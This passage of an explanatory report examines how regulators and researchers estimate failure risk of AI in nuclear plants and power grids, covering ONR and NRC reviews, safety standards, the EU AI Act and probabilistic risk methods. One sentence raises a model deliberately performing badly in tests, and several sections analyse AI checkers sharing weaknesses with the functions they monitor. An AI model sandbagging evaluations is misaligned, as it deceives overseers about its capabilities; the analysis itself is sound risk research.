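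Adelard's suggestion to use AI as an independent check on an operator's decisions relies partly on the claim that AI components always give the same output for the same input. This is true of many fixed classifiers, but not of language models that operators run with a random element. An operator who wants consistent checks from a language model has to test the model for consistency.

### What the British sandbox tested

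ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports the results of a seven-month "sandbox" in which regulators and companies discussed, before any deployment, how to justify using AI in weld inspection and nuclear waste handling. All the AI components were fixed models that learned one task from labelled examples, so the findings don't extend to language-model agents.

Some of the companies had set numerical targets for their AI components. The target for welds was a 90% probability of detecting serious defects, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard. A component could meet it by finding 29 out of 29 representative defects, or 45 out of 46. This requires only a modest number of defects, but ONR notes that good manufacturing leaves few real ones to use as examples.

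The planned inspection uses two AI components in sequence. The first looks for defects in X-ray images, and the second decides which defects are serious. A serious defect gets through if either component makes a mistake, so the two errors combine through an OR gate. If each component had an independent 10% chance of error, together they would miss 19% of serious defects. The 90% target therefore has to apply to the two components together.

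A human radiographer would review every image that the AI marked as showing a serious defect, but only a sample of the images it cleared. With a 5% sample, the radiographer would have a chance to catch only 5 of every 100 defects that the AI missed. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest, and the failure probability of the whole arrangement depends on how independent those safeguards are.

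In one of the waste projects, AI picks particular items out of mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector then verifies the radioactivity of the items picked. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to pick, while the existing manual process has sent no waste to the wrong category. If the detector examines only the items the AI picks, it can correct false alarms but can't recover the roughly 20% that the AI misses. To protect against misses, the detector would also have to check the items the AI leaves behind.

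ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing British regulation, but said that their safety would depend on detailed design and that the findings were not a formal regulatory position. In its announcement, ONR went further and said the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses could be pursued safely. The report's discussions and mock safety arguments do not establish this, because the project did not measure the failure rate of any complete system.

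ONR suggests that operators start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates. This is more useful for future estimates because early operation of a waste sorter, for example, could show how often it makes each kind of error. The approach works only if the operator can find the sorter's misses and the early controls prevent them from causing harm.

### The American gap assessment

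The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looked for places where its existing rules might not fit AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The assessment covered the commission's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The commission says the framework is generally sufficient but needs clarification in some areas.

Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 of the guides. Some guides assume a person will carry out an action, and others describe testing programmes that might omit AI. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. This guidance would help an analyst gather better evidence, but none of the recommendations is a method for calculating an AI component's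 failure probability.

The commission's working group preferred staff guidance and technical reports to new regulations, and ranked reliance on existing AI standards among the least desirable options. Guidance is easier to revise as AI changes. Until it exists, however, Dennis says applicants and reviewers will struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

The commission held another public workshop on AI in September 2026. Its recent web pages use the term "super intelligence" where older ones used "artificial intelligence". NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. The new term therefore does not mean that reactors are using more capable systems.

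### Standards, guidance and law outside the nuclear industry

Three other kinds of document apply to infrastructure more widely: functional-safety standards, cybersecurity guidance and the European Union's AI Act. Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. The main one is IEC 61508, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to apply such standards to AI. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published the guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.

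| Document | Status | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard | A failure target for each complete safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without binding requirements | None |
| Guidance on operational technology | Advice | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | Accuracy levels and test thresholds, but no failure probability |

IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability. For a safety function needed at most once a year, the strictest level requires a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For functions needed more often, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The limiter in the control room would fall into this second group if the AI functions issued two wrong instructions a month.

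Even this standard doesn't normally require a measured failure probability for conventional software. It prescribes development and testing methods that become stricter at each level, on the theory that good methods leave fewer faults. AI is therefore not the first technology to lack such a number, but engineers have decades of experience with methods for conventional software and much less evidence about which methods make AI reliable.

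ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by how well existing methods apply to them. Engineers can develop some under current safety standards, others need additional methods, and for the rest no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that is separate from it. An operator could use this distinction to argue that the control room's AI functions lie outside the safety function, which the limiter performs, but only if the AI functions and the limiter are independent.

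The guidance on operational technology advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to ensure that equipment can keep operating safely when the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is close to the nuclear regulators' approach, but it focuses more on attacks and less on equipment faults.

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI checker that protects power lines would probably qualify, but a demand forecaster probably would not unless its failure endangered people or property. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

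Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in its instructions. The Act doesn't set the threshold for a grid checker. Even if a provider truthfully reported 98% accuracy on its own test data, the operator wouldn't know how often the checker misses errors during a storm.

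The Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. From then on, a provider that learns its system has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must report it within two days. These reports could give analysts a more consistent count of severe failures than press coverage does, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often the systems were used.

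## Proposals to require probabilistic risk assessment of AI systems

The rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models resemble probabilistic risk assessment more closely than the rules for high-risk systems do. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models agree to estimate systemic risks and model how these risks could lead to harm. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

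Neither document prescribes a method for assessing risk. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is. SB 53 specifies how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but largely leaves developers to decide how to assess its likelihood. Two developers could therefore both comply and still publish results that are not comparable.

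These rules apply to model developers, not to the utilities that use their models. A utility that builds an agent on one of these models could read the developer's assessment, but it would learn more about the risk of misuse than about how often the agent misreads a network diagram.

### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that regulators could mandate standardised risk assessments, and offer a method for carrying them out. They point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network this way. Their PRA for AI framework therefore starts from an AI system's characteristics instead of its parts.

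Assessors first choose how deep the assessment will go and record the exact version of the system, the period that the estimates will cover and any assumptions, such as that the system has no internet access. They then work through a taxonomy with four categories:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as making plans or using software tools.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows about high-risk subjects, such as cybersecurity.
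- Affordances: what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending commands to equipment.
- Impact domains: where harm could occur, among individuals, in society or in nature.

The published taxonomy divides these categories into 61 aspects. Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both competence and incompetence. An AI planner could cause a blackout by misreading a network diagram, or by meeting its cost target so well that the grid has no spare capacity. Deeper assessments also look for dangerous combinations of aspects, but examining all 1,830 pairs would take a long time.

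The assessors then trace a pathway from the system to the harm. One of the harms that Wisakanto and colleagues list is a critical failure of the power grid caused by AI. In the invented control room, the six elements of such a pathway could be:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Aspect of the AI system | The AI functions can send instructions to grid equipment |
| Hazard near the system | A function issues a wrong instruction |
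| Intermediate steps | At least two checkers miss the error, and a line overloads |
| Way the risk spreads | The checkers share a weakness, and other lines take on the extra load |
| Hazard near the harm | The regional grid fails |
| Domain that suffers the harm | Society's infrastructure |

Assessors follow the pathway forwards, for example with an event tree, and backwards from the harm, for example with a fault tree. Working backwards can reveal routes to the harm that do not begin with an AI error. An assessor who asks what could overload line C may realise that two transfers, each safe on its own, could do so together.

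Assessors then estimate the severity and likelihood of the harm, choosing one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten. Suppose that 5% of the wrong instructions that the grid carries out cause a blackout costing $300 million. With the original estimate of 0.07% a month for the top event, the chance of such a blackout within a year is about 1 in 2,400, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The cost falls in the second severity level, which starts at $200 million. The framework's lookup table converts this combination into a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

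Each likelihood band is narrower than the uncertainty in this example. When the component failure rates were known only as intervals, the top event's probability ranged from 0.0006% to 2% a month. That range covers five likelihood bands and gives risk levels from 1 to 5. If the functions and checkers share a base model, the probability is 4.8% a month and the risk level is also 5. An assessor who reported only a risk level of 3 would hide most of this uncertainty.

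The framework has two safeguards against this. Members of an assessment team make separate estimates, compare their reasoning where they disagree, and use the highest estimate that remains. They also keep a log of their evidence, assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For the control room, the team would have to record its assumption that the checkers fail independently, and a reviewer could challenge it without repeating the whole assessment.

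The results go into a report card, which shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects. This prevents a serious scenario from being averaged with milder ones, but it doesn't account for disjunctive failure. If ten independent scenarios each had a 1 in 2,400 chance per year of causing the $300 million blackout, the chance that at least one did so would be about 1 in 240. That would raise the risk level from 3 to 4, but the report card would still show a 3. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem. The likelihood scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

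Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from risk experts, but their paper contains no completed assessment of a real system. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether two teams would assign the same risk levels to the same system. The workbook that implements the method is an alpha version released in November 2024, according to the project's web page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*.

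### Scenario-based estimation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give up some of this breadth to estimate a few scenarios in more detail. For the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, they calculate:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI increases these figures to 60 groups, six attempts a year and a 3% success rate, the expected damage rises to $54 million a year. The difference of $34 million is the added risk from AI, which the researchers call uplift.

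One method estimates the risk without AI from historical data and case studies, and the risk with AI from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. An expert takes a benchmark task and estimates the probability that one step of an attack would succeed if that task were the hardest the attacker's AI could reliably complete. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to the probability of success. When a new model appears, an analyst can use its score to read a new estimate from the curve without consulting the experts again.

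For each estimate, experts state a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate experts with different backgrounds. To test their review process, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. The test does not show that the figures he accepted were correct.

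*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, including one that disrupts infrastructure. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and simulated experts produced estimates on a larger scale. Compared with the human experts, the simulated ones gave similar probabilities but lower figures for quantities such as the number of attacks, and they were less uncertain. Simulated experts played by one language model may share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

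The method combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. Several alternative routes to the same result meet at an OR gate, for which the general formula is:

Pr(result) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k routes in the model, and the leak is the probability that the result occurs by some other route. If three routes have probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the result has a probability of 3.5% without a leak and 5.4% with a leak of 2%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may have missed some routes, but their calculation is the same as if the list were complete.

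The method only partly accounts for shared causes. In each run of the simulation, all the values come from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are not offset by an optimist's low ones. An analyst can also model a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that influences several steps. But the method treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although better AI could raise both.

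Multiplying the average number of attempted attacks by the average success rate can make the estimate of successful attacks too low if the two rise together. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be weak or strong. With the weak model, attackers make 100 attempts a year and 1% succeed. With the strong one, they make 1,000 attempts and 10% succeed. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 100, or about 50 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (550) by the average success rate (5.5%) gives only about 30.

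The estimates for every scenario will also be too low at once if testers fail to discover what a model can do, or if the model deliberately performs badly in tests. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to be the largest source of uncertainty once analysts include it.

### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, use Bayesian networks to determine whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. Their network connects the conditions that together determine the risk, including the defences, rather than following one attack step by step. The case study is phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

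The inputs are expert estimates, which the analyst can update as test results and incident reports arrive. Suppose a regulator requires the control room's operator to pause the AI functions if the probability of a wrong action is above 0.1% a month. Experts think there is a 5% chance that the checkers share the functions' weaknesses. If they do, the monthly probability of a wrong action is 4.8%; otherwise it is 0.07%. The average, weighted by these chances, is about 0.3%, which is above the limit.

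The operator now gives the checkers some real mistakes made by the functions. The majority vote misses half of such mistakes if the checkers share the functions' weaknesses, and 0.7% if they don't. When the vote catches the first four mistakes, the chance of a shared weakness falls from 5% to 0.3%, and the average falls to 0.09%, which is below the limit. Experts who began with a 50% chance of a shared weakness would need to see eight caught mistakes. A short test settles the experts' disagreement in this case because the miss rates under the two possibilities are so different. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are a fair sample and that the checkers have either the full weakness or none, so a milder weakness could go unnoticed.

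The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists three limitations of this approach. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The network's probability tables can grow exponentially as it becomes more complex. Experts also have little historical data to base their estimates on.

### What the workshop left open

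The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants doubted that current methods cover enough of the possible scenarios to estimate total risk. An estimate from a few scenarios may be only a lower bound. Such an estimate can help a developer choose between safeguards, but a regulator who wants to show that a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

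More detail does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate, because each added parameter could be correlated with the others. Five parameters form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and the 23 components in the control room form 253. Most current models avoid estimating these correlations by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

Many participants expected several models to be more useful than one. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most. This agreement is reassuring only if the models rest on different assumptions. For example, if both are built on the assumption that the checkers fail independently, the results of both will favour adding a fourth checker.

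Validating the risk models was the hardest problem. Insurers can compare flood models with flood records, but there are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models describe. The participants suggested testing parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novices complete one step of an attack. They also wanted analysts to track the assumptions behind each estimate and revise the estimate whenever an assumption no longer holds, not only on fixed dates.

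Participants also disagreed about who should do the work. Some thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. The paper adds that an organisation should not both advise a developer and audit it. Participants also wanted an independent body to collect confidential reports, as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does. That system exists because companies hesitated to share information directly with regulators. A similar system for utilities could collect reports of near misses that a company would rather not publish.

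### Adapting the methods to infrastructure

The scenario and threshold proposals deal mainly with misuse and loss of control, and their published applications concern cyberattacks. The PRA for AI framework is broader and includes ordinary malfunctions, but its authors also designed it for general-purpose AI. The three methods treat the main gaps in an infrastructure estimate differently:

| | PRA for AI | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian thresholds |
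|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown rates | Likelihood bands with recorded reasons | Expert ranges linked to benchmark scores | Expert estimates updated with evidence |
| Shared causes | Prompts to look for them, but no method for failures across several AI systems | Possible to include, but alternative routes count as independent | Direct links between causes and effects |
| Omitted paths | A broad taxonomy, but no allowance for what it misses | A leak term set to zero | Only the causes that the analyst includes |

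An operator could use the taxonomy to search for failures, a Bayesian network to connect them, and a leak term above zero to account for failures the search misses. The operator could estimate the leak term from the share of past incidents whose causes were missing from the fault tree.

The inputs would also have to change. An accident has no attacker, so instead of the number of attacks, the analyst would estimate how often the grid uses each AI component and under what conditions. Tests of the components connected as they are in operation would replace cybersecurity benchmarks. Operators have an advantage over analysts of catastrophic misuse because AI components may make small errors often enough to provide data for checking individual parts of the risk model.

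The comparison with a baseline is worth keeping. Suppose human operators without AI would carry out a wrong instruction in 0.2% of months. The AI system would reduce that risk by about two-thirds if its own rate were 0.07%, but would multiply it by 24 if its rate were 4.8%. The operator therefore can't tell whether AI makes the control room safer without knowing whether the functions and checkers share a weakness.

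Some shared causes also affect more than one utility. Suppose 50 utilities each have a 1% chance per year of losing their AI tools. On average, one utility is affected every two years, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 utilities lose their tools in the same year is practically zero. If all 50 depend on one model, that chance could be as high as 1%, and no utility would have a neighbour with working tools to help it. Each utility's assessment would give the same 1% in both cases, so a regulator would need to know which utilities use which models.

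A model of a power grid has to include feedback between lines. An analyst can represent this in a Bayesian network by repeating the network for successive moments, so that line C at one moment affects line D at the next, but this adds many probabilities to estimate. It may be simpler to use the network for the AI components and a physical simulation for the lines.

### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

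The objection that analysts cannot list an AI system's failures in advance applies to all three proposals, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of it. They compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and they say their framework cannot fully address unknown risks.

They propose that analysts work backwards from the harm as well as forwards from the AI system. An analyst can tell that a transfer would overload a line without knowing why an AI function might order it. This works when the component can affect the grid only through a few known actions, but less well for an agent that can write its own software.

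Frequent changes to AI systems create a second difficulty. If experts need a month to assess one scenario and a supplier updates its model every month, the assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. Recording the assumptions makes the assessment easier to revise, because an update usually affects only some of them. A new version of the checkers' model would change their miss rate and perhaps their shared weaknesses, but not the limits of the power lines. The operator would still have to retest the checkers after every update.

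People may also trust a guess more than they should when it is stated as a number. An estimate of 0.07% a month looks like a measurement, even if half of its inputs were guesses made in a meeting. An approval threshold makes this worse, because a company can choose the assumptions that produce a passing result. If the limit for the control room were 0.12% a month, the system would pass with a beta factor of 0.1 and fail with one of 0.2. Without data on joint failures, the regulator could not show that the company had chosen the wrong value. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could seriously degrade an assessment. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures, but that advice is easily lost when someone copies the figures into a summary.

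Supporters of quantification reply that words can be even harder to challenge than numbers. If an analyst says that AI will "significantly" increase damage, almost any outcome fits the prediction. But if the analyst predicts a tenfold increase and the damage doesn't change, others have good reason to revise the model. Numbers also show where experts disagree. Two engineers who both call a risk "moderate" may be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

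A rough estimate can also be enough to choose between designs. Suppose the operator can keep the three AI checkers or replace them with one conventional checker that misses 2% of wrong instructions. If the AI checkers fail independently, their vote misses only 0.7%, so they are the better choice. If their beta factor is above about one-third, the vote misses more than 2% and the conventional checker is better. The operator therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether beta is above or below about one-third. Comparing designs is a stronger reason to quantify risk than the hope of an accurate total, but the analyst must include dependence in the comparison, because assuming independence would always favor the AI checkers.

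### Nuclear safety without probabilities

Regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years before anyone completed a full probabilistic risk assessment. They relied on deterministic rules, which a design must meet regardless of how likely a failure is. Engineers had to show that a reactor could withstand a fixed list of accidents. They also had to provide several barriers against the release of radioactivity, an approach called defence in depth. Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system had to keep working after the failure of any one component.

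Such rules suit AI components because they don't require a failure rate. A regulator could extend the single-failure criterion to shared causes by treating a weakness in a base model as one failure. The control room whose functions and checkers all use the same base model would then fail the review, since one weakness could both produce a wrong instruction and cause the checkers to miss it. The regulator would not need to estimate beta, and the company could not pass by choosing a favourable number.

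Deterministic rules have gaps too, because someone has to choose the list of accidents and may omit important ones. Before Three Mile Island, reviewers had complained that regulation neglected small leaks and operator error. The single-failure criterion also treats a fault that occurs every month like one that occurs once in a million years, so an operator can't use it to decide which to fix first or whether two barriers are enough.

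According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues favour deterministic guarantees against events that are unacceptable under any circumstances, and probabilistic assessment for other risks. In the control room, a rule could forbid any instruction that would overload a line, and the electronic limiter could enforce it. The operator would still need to estimate how often the limiter fails and how often the AI functions omit a transfer that the grid needs.
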